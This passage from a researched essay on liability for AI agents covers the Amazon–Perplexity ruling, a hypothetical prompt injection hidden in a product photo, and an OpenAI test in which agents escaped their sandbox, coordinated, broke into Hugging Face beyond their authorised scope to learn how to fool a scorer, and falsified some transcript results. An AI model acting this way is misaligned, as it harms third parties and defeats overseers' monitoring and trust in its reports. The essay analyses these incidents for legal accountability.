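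This is a defensible reading of a law against hacking. The digital-rights group EFF, whose description of the system the judges praised as the clearest, says that large companies too often use the CFAA to bully developers of useful tools. But the reading is a weak account of who is acting. Suppose Perplexity ran the browser on its own servers and showed the customer a picture of it. She would type the same request, the same model would choose the same ink, and she would have the same control over the purchase. However, Perplexity's machines would be communicating directly with Amazon's, and both Cooley and Ropes & Gray warn developers that such a design might lead to a different result.

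Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and added comments to McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what agent providers do for their users. At some point, which he calls "undefined and currently invisible", the law treats the provider as the one acting. He predicts inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

### What the judges left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, and sent the case back to the lower court. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In a footnote, they said Amazon could still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service.

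A website can succeed by suing for breach of contract. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorised access. hiQ then lost in the lower court for breaching LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against it. Amazon's conditions, however, are most clearly a contract with its customers. They are legally easier to enforce against a customer than against Perplexity, but a shop has much less reason to want to act against its own customers.

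The judges also acknowledged that an agent with more autonomy might be treated differently. Ropes & Gray describes the Assistant as unable to operate without the user's direction. Another agent might check a customer's printer every month and reorder ink from a seller it selects, with no new request. It is harder to say that the customer is then the one accessing the store, especially if she has forgotten that the agent exists. Since the software would still not be a person, courts would have to either hold her to an instruction from months ago or treat the provider as the one accessing the store.

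Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August. MLex (2026) quotes Amazon's argument that site owners are "best positioned" to guard against agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences". The court left its ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its approach with two moves that Constantin (2026) describes as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Constantin reported on 21 September that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling depends on what those servers communicated with. Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, a new AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove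 Amazon from it. Amazon said that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use stored details without seeing them. Customers who sent Muse to the store got a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to.

### When the customer never saw the mistake

The ruling is attractive for attribution because each Comet purchase is tied to a customer with an account, a means of payment and usually a delivery address. This customer is ordinarily also the operator. Shambaugh had none of these details for MJ Rathbun's operator.

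But the judges decided only who accessed Amazon's store. Suppose a seller hides instructions in a product photo that cause the Assistant to order a $300 pack of ink instead of a $15 one. The seller planted the text, Amazon displayed it, and Perplexity's servers read it and sent back the instruction to buy. The customer asked for the cheapest ink and may have been in another room. Only her name is obvious from the order record, though she did the least to cause the mistake. The judges wanted to spare customers from criminal liability, and they did so by treating customers as the ones who act. Goldman asks where the ruling leaves users legally, and whether Amazon could now bring claims against them.

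Amazon would have only the product page and the order as evidence, while Perplexity would have the screenshots and instructions, if it kept them. Without some sign that an agent was shopping, Amazon would have no particular reason to ask Perplexity for those records. It also couldn't tell whether a customer who blamed the Assistant had simply changed her mind about the purchase.

Amazon might refund her, as shops often do with small mistakes, and nobody would need to trace anything. A larger theft would be harder to sort out. A thief who logs in with a stolen password often does so from an unfamiliar device or place, which a shop can treat as a warning. If someone hijacks the Assistant and has it send a tablet computer to a stranger, the shop doesn't get that warning, because the order comes from the customer's own computer, in a browser where she is already logged in.

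## The Hugging Face intrusion: an operator that did not know its agents were responsible

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. For more than a week, OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible. Hugging Face was looking for an unknown attacker, while the records of the agents' activity were on OpenAI's computers. By contrast, MJ Rathbun's operator could have recognised the agent as their own, and a Comet customer usually knows when the Assistant is shopping for her.

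The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, describes it as 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the test without its usual safeguards against hacking, in an environment that was meant to have no open internet access. The agents got out of that environment, and between 11 and 13 July they used stolen credentials and software flaws to enter part of Hugging Face's production systems and copy private data and code. OpenAI had trained the models, hosted them and set their tasks, so it was model developer, model vendor and operator at once. Finding out who had started the agents therefore did not require another company's logs.

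### How the two companies found the connection

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and made the intrusion public on 16 July. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model or the operator. It thought the model might be a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) with no restrictions. Either would suggest that the attacker had looked for a model that would help. In fact, the model's own developer had switched off its safeguards for a test.

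OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data, according to the technical report that OpenAI published in August. (A timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July.) At that point, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the intrusion.

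On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual account activity inside its research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run and began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours after the alert. They had no reason yet to connect the activity with Hugging Face, because the alert came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the earlier intrusion.

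OpenAI matched its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. The agents had been storing files in a stranger's account at another service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion. It also reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account.

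When OpenAI (2026) announced its responsibility on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This slightly overstates what the team discovered on its own. The team found that agents were misbehaving, but it needed Hugging Face's answer to learn that they had also carried out the intrusion.

### What each company could see

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
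|---|---|---|
| Records of the agents | Their actions on its systems, and some logs from an outside server they had used | Transcripts of their actions and reasoning |
| Stolen credentials | Which ones it had replaced after the intrusion | Copies of some, among the agents' stored files |
| Other shared clues | The name of an OpenAI server; the Organization 1 account | Its own server; the Organization 1 account |
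| Missing before the match | The model, the operator and the operator's purpose | Any sign that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the attacker over four and a half days. But many of the accounts and machines in those records belonged to other people, who were victims too. The agents had used Hugging Face users' leaked credentials, the Organization 1 account, and a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet. An investigator following the trail backwards would have reached these people first. Victims were also easy to misidentify. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had to amend its account to make clear that the agents had not hacked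 Modal itself.

The name of OpenAI's server was Hugging Face's best clue, but someone who had broken into OpenAI could have left the same trace, and OpenAI, as a possible victim, had just written to Hugging Face. OpenAI's report does not include when Hugging Face noticed the name, so it is unclear whether Hugging Face overlooked it, misread it or found it late.

OpenAI's records contained the rest of the answer, but nobody was searching them for an attack on Hugging Face. The company already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but used it mainly on internal coding work and less on research tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that claim in hindsight, after studying the incident and improving the software.

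The credentials linked the two sets of records because each company had found them separately. The match was limited evidence, since many people can obtain the same stolen credentials and the agents had found some of theirs already exposed on the public internet. OpenAI's report concludes only that the match made it possible that both companies were investigating the same incident. The server name and the outside account were much stronger evidence of a connection.

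### How many agents took part, and what they wanted

OpenAI let two researchers from METR, the nonprofit that measures AI time horizons, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate through a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

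Hugging Face had inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI at first gave the same explanation. METR found that most of the agents were more interested in how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They had worked out the required answers another way, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the scorer.

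METR used AI tools to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. METR did not have time to inspect these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate, so Hugging Face's explanation was more incomplete than wrong. A victim could not easily guess either motive from its logs. The scorer that worried the agents did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, and they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

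The transcripts are much better evidence of motive than anything Hugging Face held, but the agents had learned to tamper with them. METR found that an agent had made the record show a false result for a command in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, though it could not rule out subtler ones. An investigator who relies on an operator's logs therefore has to consider whether the agent, as well as the operator, could have altered them.

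The conditions of METR's investigation also limit what it could establish. OpenAI chose the dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that it disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze transcripts too long for people to read. Responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a commenter on the online forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have.

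The sequence of events from 17 to 20 July comes mainly from OpenAI's account. METR does not confirm it, because how OpenAI detected and responded to the incident was outside METR's remit. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation in the investigation, but his praise does not confirm the details.

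### What OpenAI intended and what it knew

OpenAI instructed each agent to exploit a target program through one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The instructions did not authorise an attack on Hugging Face, and many agents recognised this. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found one agent that refused to join on ethical grounds. It also found between three and six that considered reporting such behaviour to a human, but none that tried to.

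Some agents were following orders from other agents. In METR's sample of 100, 25 joined the attack at least partly because another agent had assigned them work or because they were dividing up the labour. An investigator trying to find out who told one of these agents to attack Hugging Face would find another agent, whose instructions from OpenAI did not mention Hugging Face either.

Unlike MJ Rathbun's operator, OpenAI let outsiders read its agents' records, and METR found no sign in them that a person had ordered the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed", which fits the evidence. From outside, however, thousands of coordinated actions against one company over several days look like the work of someone who wanted to break in.

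But OpenAI may have been careless even though nobody ordered the intrusion. People at OpenAI chose a hacking test, switched off safeguards and trained the main model to be highly persistent. They also had warnings. OpenAI reports that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using an internal server as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of that server. They rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling the July response did not understand that the agents had been communicating, or why it mattered.

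OpenAI was unaware of the Hugging Face intrusion, but it is much less accurate to say it was unaware of the behaviour that led to it, because different employees had seen parts of that behaviour over six weeks. There is no single answer to what an operator of this size knew, since the employees who saw warning signs could not always stop the tests.

Schneier asks why prosecutors are not charging OpenAI under the CFAA, the hacking law that Amazon used against Perplexity. He compares the incident to the Morris worm, a 1988 experiment that spread across the early internet. A commenter replied that prosecutors could prove intent in that case, whereas OpenAI's conduct looks more like recklessness. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack, and that case is also about inadequate safeguards.

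### Would the investigation have worked with another operator?

On one reading, ordinary investigation worked. The companies found the match four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and a week after the intrusion ended. They used security logs, preserved files and direct contact, without a register of agents or a court order. Investigators might have reached OpenAI even if it had kept quiet, because Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence and had already gone to law enforcement.

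The other reading is that the investigation worked because of who the operator was. OpenAI had security monitoring, staff who could respond on a Sunday, and an existing relationship with the victim. It looked through its agents' files, asked Hugging Face about what it found, and said publicly that it was responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, came forward only anonymously. Someone running agents from a rented server might have no monitoring, and might delete everything after reading about the intrusion in the news.

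Luck also helped, because OpenAI only started the search that led to the match after agents had gone on to attack its own network. If they had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have happened. On 17 July, two capable companies were already in contact about the right incident and had most of the evidence between them, but they needed three more days and a chance discovery of shared credentials to see the connection. The second reading is therefore better supported, though the server name might have revealed OpenAI's role even if it had said nothing.

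Smaller victims had less chance of working out what had happened. OpenAI disclosed in an update on 28 July that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more during other tests. In two of the four accounts, the agents only read the contents. The owner of such an account might see only a login with a valid credential and would have little reason to investigate. OpenAI found these cases by reviewing its agents' activity and promised to notify the services. The signals that Chocron and colleagues propose planting would help in such cases only if vendors also searched the logs of their internal tests.

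There is less evidence about other laboratories. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, which suggests that unsanctioned communication is not limited to OpenAI's models. The reports do not show that those agents broke into anyone else's systems. A commenter on Schneier's post recalled reading about other AIs hacking other companies but could not find the story. The number of publicly known cases is a poor guide to how often such intrusions happen, because a victim may never learn whose agents were responsible unless the operator investigates and tells them.

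## What the law asks of operators, developers and platforms

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion. The case is about what an operator owes other people when its agents do something it did not ask for. The court does not need to identify the operator, because OpenAI had already said the agents were its own.

### California's case against OpenAI

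In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models without proper oversight even though it knew they were dangerous, ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. He dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable".

The suit rests on two California laws. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants the court to end the practices, make the defendants surrender any profits from them, and penalize each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC,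 $2,500 per violation. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who received a misleading assurance. Either way, the penalties would not compensate Hugging Face, because Bonta is suing on behalf of the public.

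The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove. A court can compare OpenAI's promises about monitoring with its records, without deciding how far anyone controlled the agents. To prove public nuisance, Bonta has to show a danger to the public at large. He alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases of health information. He argues that almost anything relying on a computer system or internet connection could be at risk next time. If he can prove the other attacks, they would help to show a pattern, but his argument about future risk would require a court to judge incidents that have not happened.

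Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also cited the company's published reports and strengthened safeguards. Pointing to other laboratories with the same problem is a poor answer to a charge of misleading the public. It might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal, though precautions that are normal across an industry can still be careless. As of early December there were no reports of a ruling, and Bonta's allegations remain unproven.

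### Negligence

A private victim would be more likely to start with negligence. The victim has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), California's civil code already makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. An agent running on somebody's computer fits that description without any new law. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the common law of torts, including negligence, to be the main law governing advanced AI until legislators regulate its development more closely.

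Foreseeability is the obvious weak point. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warned that courts may struggle because autonomous systems can behave in ways their developers and deployers cannot foresee. Much depends on how specifically the harm must have been foreseeable. Hardly anyone would have predicted that a coding agent would research a matplotlib maintainer and accuse him of insecurity. It is much easier to foresee that an agent with a blog, an instruction not to back down and nobody checking its posts will publish something unfair about someone. Courts usually ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, which favours the victim. Each publicised incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. OpenAI is in a weaker position on this point than MJ Rathbun's operator, because its staff had seen agents using unauthorised message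 boards weeks before the intrusion.

The type of harm can also make a tort claim difficult. Ramakrishnan describes tort law as society's most general legal means of governing serious risks of physical injury, but people harmed by agents that act online mostly lose money, time, privacy or reputation. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial loss. Shambaugh's natural claim would be defamation. A private individual generally has to prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact to others and was at least negligent about whether it was true. The agent's invented details might count as false statements of fact, but its remarks about his insecurity look more like opinion. An operator who never read the post could say they had no view on its truth, so the claim would depend on whether it was careless to let the agent publish without reading the post first.

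There is also little settled practice to measure an operator against; for example, nobody has established how often a reasonable person reads an agent's logs. Kolt considers borrowing a rule from the law on human agents, under which special skills raise the standard of care. An agent built for medicine or finance would then have to meet a higher standard than a general one. But he worries that OpenAI and Google might respond by avoiding specialised agents and leaving them to companies with less money to spend on safety.

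### Product liability and strict liability

A product liability claim is made against whoever made or sold the agent. The victim must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. If the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

It is not settled whether an agent is a product. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that the standard American summary of product liability law is about tangible goods that a business sells, and OpenClaw is free software. The National Law Review adds that the usual analysis of a design defect needs a specific piece of programming, and a language model's output does not trace back to one. This objection is stronger for the model than for the software around it. If a program lets an agent publish about named people without approval, somebody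 chose that design, and the obvious alternative is to require approval. But the program's maker would reply that the operator wrote or accepted the combative personality file and could have required approval.

Courts have let some claims of this type go forward. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide after he used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida refused in 2025 to dismiss all of a suit that included strict liability and negligence claims, The National Law Review reports. Florida's attorney general has since sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, alleging negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. The *Garcia* decision offers only modest support for a victim like Shambaugh, because it came early in a case about harm to a chatbot's own user.

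Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without proof of carelessness. Outside product cases, American courts mostly reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, which are uncommon and carry a high risk of physical harm even when people take care. Ordinary AI agents are widely used and don't carry that kind of risk. Testing hacking agents with their safeguards switched off comes closer to meeting the standard, though the harm to Hugging Face was not physical.

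A legislature could impose strict liability on operators. That would end arguments over foreseeability and give operators a reason to avoid risky uses as well as careless ones. But a hobbyist who took every sensible precaution would owe as much as one who took none, and victims would often win judgments that hobbyists could not pay.

### Agency law and Kolt's analogy

The common law of agency governs people who act for others, such as lawyers and company directors. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a principal (the person an agent acts for) is liable for the agent's wrongs if they fall within the authority the principal gave or if the principal later approves them. The principal is also liable for negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent. MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent run for six more days with the attack still online, which looks a little like approval, but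 the operator also recalls telling it to act more professionally.

An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, because it is not a person. Kolt uses agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents as analogies to show where delegation goes wrong.

The first difficulty is that an agent usually knows more about its work than the principal does. A human agent has a duty to pass on important facts. Kolt doubts that anyone can apply this duty to software while researchers cannot reliably establish what a model "knows" or whether it reports that knowledge accurately. OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' work, but some agents had altered them.

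Discretion causes problems even when the agent is honest. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment, without specifying the platform, the customers to approach or the acceptable sales methods. A human agent has to interpret such instructions reasonably and sometimes ask for clarification. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about what their principals want, so that they ask more often.

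The duty of loyalty requires a human agent to act for the principal's benefit and not to profit on the side. A shopping agent that steered customers to sellers who paid its provider would break the equivalent rule. But loyalty to an operator does not protect other people. The agent MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh while trying to get its code accepted, which was the job its operator had given it. Kolt therefore wants agents to serve interests beyond those of their users.

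Agency law, applied directly, could also reward neglect. A principal's liability depends partly on control, so an operator who never supervised an agent might owe less than one who tried. Kolt thinks it more practical to divide liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. That would often shift some liability from individual operators to model developers and agent providers. This is a sensible principle for a legislature, but a judge deciding a negligence claim cannot hold a company liable just because it is the richest in the chain.

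### Tracing fault through an agent's behaviour

Mukherjee and Chang start with a harder case, in which a user asks an agent, CreatorBot, for a report on market trends. CreatorBot designs and launches several more agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the software. The user gave a lawful, general instruction and could not supervise the copying. The developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses.

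Mukherjee and Chang propose Operational Agency, a way of using an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it. A court would treat how the agent pursued goals as a proxy for intent, what it predicted as a proxy for foresight, and its safeguards as a proxy for the standard of care. The court would then place these findings in a graph that links the agents with the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped them, and use those links to divide responsibility. The agent remains property throughout. Mukherjee and Chang compare this approach to other legal devices that assign responsibility to someone who can bear it, including the Roman rules that made masters liable for enslaved people's business dealings.

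The proxy for safeguards is the most useful of the three. Switching off a filter or giving an agent unchecked publishing rights is a human decision, and records can show who made it. The proxy for intent is riskier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face persistently tried to fool a scorer, but they had come up with that goal themselves, and no such scorer existed. A court that treated their goal as evidence of OpenAI's intent would reach the wrong conclusion. It could still ask whether OpenAI had been careless in training its models to be so persistent that such an attack was likely.

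The graph also requires a lot of evidence. CreatorBot's user, developer and deployer would each have to produce records, and a court can compel only parties it has identified.

### What California's AB 316 settles

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added a section to the state's civil code limiting the defenses available in AI cases. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

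Air Canada made the best-known attempt at such an argument. Its chatbot had told a passenger that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this kind of defence, so AB 316 mainly rules out an argument that was already failing.

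The trade groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts might read the California Legislature's *AB 316* as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified the point, and the final text lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of anyone else. The law firm Baker Botts stresses that AB 316 does not create strict liability, and that the person suing still has to prove the rest of the case.

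Under California's AB 316, a defendant in an ordinary damages claim can't avoid liability by showing that no human directed the agent. The defendant can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did, and the more autonomous the agent, the more plausible this argument is. Defendants may therefore be able to make some of the argument that AB 316 bars by presenting it as a claim about foreseeability. A judge would have to separate the barred defence, that the agent decided by itself, from the possibly valid one that no careful person would have expected what it did.

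AB 316 creates no new right to sue and does not divide blame between a developer and an operator. Its effect on Bonta's case is uncertain because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff in that case is the people of California. Other states may choose differently. Baker Botts notes that a Texas law with the same starting date emphasises intentional misconduct, which would be hard to prove against an operator who was merely careless.

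### Does Section 230 cover an agent's post?

The company that hosts an agent's posts is in a different legal position from the operator because Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability as the publisher of what others post. Dynamis LLP's *Section 230 Under Fire* explains that the defendant must provide an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content must come from another party. GitHub would easily meet the first two conditions if Shambaugh sued it for defamation over the agent's blog.

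The third part is less certain. The statute defines the other party as a "person or entity" responsible for creating or developing the content. JD Supra's *Social Links* describes this as awkward for Moltbook, where software is supposed to write the posts. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* likewise notes that the traditional use of the law assumes a user is posting.

A court would probably still protect GitHub. As Lawfare points out, the definition includes anyone responsible for the content "in whole or in part". MJ Rathbun's operator installed the program, gave it accounts and told it to blog often, which makes that person partly responsible for what it wrote. GitHub would not need to know the operator's name to show that the post came from someone else. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool supports this reading, though that case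 concerned another statute.

The protection weakens when the platform supplies the agent, because the disputed words may then be the platform's own. Lawfare's example is Grok, the chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. Treating the chatbot as a separate speaker would protect the platform again, but Reason quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's warning that immunity for an AI's libels would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person". Jess Miers, another law professor, rejects the idea that a chatbot is a separate speaker, because she sees chatbots as tightly controlled systems that reflect their developers' intentions.

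Section 230 protects users of online services as well as providers, so an operator might similarly argue that the words came from the model vendor and that the operator only passed them on. This argument should also fail because of the phrase "in whole or in part", at least for an operator who gave the agent its goal and personality.

Even on the ordinary reading of the law, Shambaugh is in much the position Volokh describes, because GitHub is probably immune and the person who is not immune has not been publicly identified.

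### Notices and trader checks under the Digital Services Act

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting company avoids liability for illegal content only if it does not know about the content or acts quickly once it does. Article 16 requires hosting companies to let anyone report such content. A report should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location and normally include the sender's name and email address. The report does not have to identify the author, so the procedure works equally well for posts by agents and people.

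A report establishes that the company knows about illegal content only if a diligent company could see that the content was illegal without a detailed legal examination, so not every report obliges it to remove something. A post offering stolen card numbers easily meets this test, but an essay accusing a maintainer of hypocrisy and insecurity probably does not, because its legality depends on national defamation law and on which statements are true.

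After removing a post, a platform generally has to tell the affected user why and offer a way to complain. The Act defines users as natural or legal persons, so the user is the operator, not the software. In practice, the explanation goes to whatever address the account has. If that is the agent's own mailbox, the agent may read the explanation and write a complaint without telling its operator about either. Platforms must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, but an operator who gave no real name can register again.

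The Act's strongest identity rule, Article 30, covers only marketplaces where consumers buy from traders. Before a trader can sell there, the marketplace must collect their name, address, telephone number, email address, identity document, payment account details and any trade register number, and make its best efforts to check them. A business that lets an agent run its shop must supply the same details. The rule does not cover a customer who shops through Comet, because she is the buyer, or someone whose agent offers free code to matplotlib. Small marketplaces are generally exempt.

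European authorities can also order a platform to provide information about a particular user, but only information the platform has already collected for its service.

### Should a platform's design count against it?

A platform decides how easily an agent can open an account, how fast it can post and what records remain. The platform profits from the agent's activity, and the victim has no say in it. A large platform is an obvious candidate for some of the liability under Kolt's two criteria, the ability to prevent harm and the resources to repair it.

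American courts have accepted a version of this argument. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Section 230 did not apply because the claim concerned Snap's own design rather than a user's post. But in *Herrick v. Grindr* (2019), another appeals court rejected a suit claiming that a dating app lacked safeguards against a man who used fake profiles to send strangers to his former partner's home. An agent's attack through an ordinary account is closer to *Herrick*, because the harm comes from what the account posted and the alleged design flaw is the platform's failure to stop it.

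The main objection to giving platforms a duty to prevent harm by agents is that they would respond by blocking all agents. A platform that can't tell careful agents from reckless ones would have to pay for the harm the reckless ones cause and would gain little from the careful ones. Section 230 also broadly protects a platform's decisions to take content down, so blocking agents would carry much less legal risk than allowing them. Amazon already wants to keep out other companies' shopping agents, partly because of its own advertising business, and the duty would give it a respectable reason to do so.

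The objection is strong against general liability for whatever agents do, but much weaker against narrower duties, such as acting on a specific warning about an account or keeping records that would help a court find its owner. A platform could meet those duties without predicting which agents will misbehave. The duties would not compensate a victim for the original attack, but they would shorten it and improve the chance of finding someone who can pay.

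### Blaming the nearest human

Naming a human can also be unfair. When an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the person closest to it, even if that person had little control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the front of a car, which takes the force of a crash. Examples include the customer whose Assistant buys a $300 pack of ink because of hidden text in a product photo, and a junior employee whose name is on the account that a company's agents use.

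The law offers some protection against this. Negligence depends on what a person could reasonably have done, and a customer who asked for the cheapest ink did nothing careless. If someone sues her, AB 316 allows her to present evidence that the seller, Amazon or Perplexity was more at fault. An operator who can be identified isn't necessarily liable, and may only have to explain what happened and switch the agent off.

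But she would need evidence, and most of it would be on Perplexity's servers. Baker Botts warns businesses that AB 316 applies even to a company that could see little of how its supplier's model worked, and advises them to keep test results and monitoring logs and to check who bears the loss under their contracts. A large company can do that, but a hobbyist or a shopper accepts the supplier's standard terms, which may put the risk on them. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that liability still has important gaps, especially for model developers. When developers escape liability, the operator is usually the next to be sued, so better ways of finding operators could make this unfairness worse unless developers and agent providers also have to open their records.

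Kolt also describes the opposite risk, that when many companies are in the chain, each can blame another or the agent's autonomy, and none is held responsible. It is fair to protect an operator who could not have prevented the harm, but an operator who chose not to monitor the agent would want the same protection. A court can distinguish the two by asking what controls were available and whether the operator used them, and for that it again needs the operator's logs.

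### When nobody can find the operator

In American courts, a victim can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and then ask for an order requiring a platform to disclose who holds an account. Bonta's complaint lists "Does 1–100" beside OpenAI to cover defendants he may identify later. Suing this way gives the victim more time to identify the defendant, which matters because in California, for instance, a victim generally has only a year to sue for defamation. But a court cannot make an unnamed person pay or hand over logs, and it can do little to make that person stop.

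None of these claims can proceed unless the victim can identify the operator. In negligence, the victim can't show what precautions the operator took or skipped without knowing who it was. Under agency principles, the victim can't hold a principal responsible for an instruction without knowing who gave it. Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault, but the victim would still have to identify a defendant.

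A victim can bring a product claim without finding the operator, provided they know which product to blame. Shambaugh knew that MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw but not which companies' models it had used. The maker could also blame the missing operator, since AB 316 still allows defendants to present evidence that others were at fault. In California, a defendant who is partly at fault generally pays only its share of losses such as distress and damage to reputation. If a jury put 80% of the fault on an operator nobody could find, the victim would collect only 20% of those losses.

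A subpoena to GitHub might produce an email address that belonged to the agent and the network address of a rented server. The next companies to ask would be the ones that hosted the agent's models, because their accounts are more likely to belong to a paying customer. But those companies would need a way to tell which customer's session the post came from.

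## Tracing an agent through the company that hosts its model

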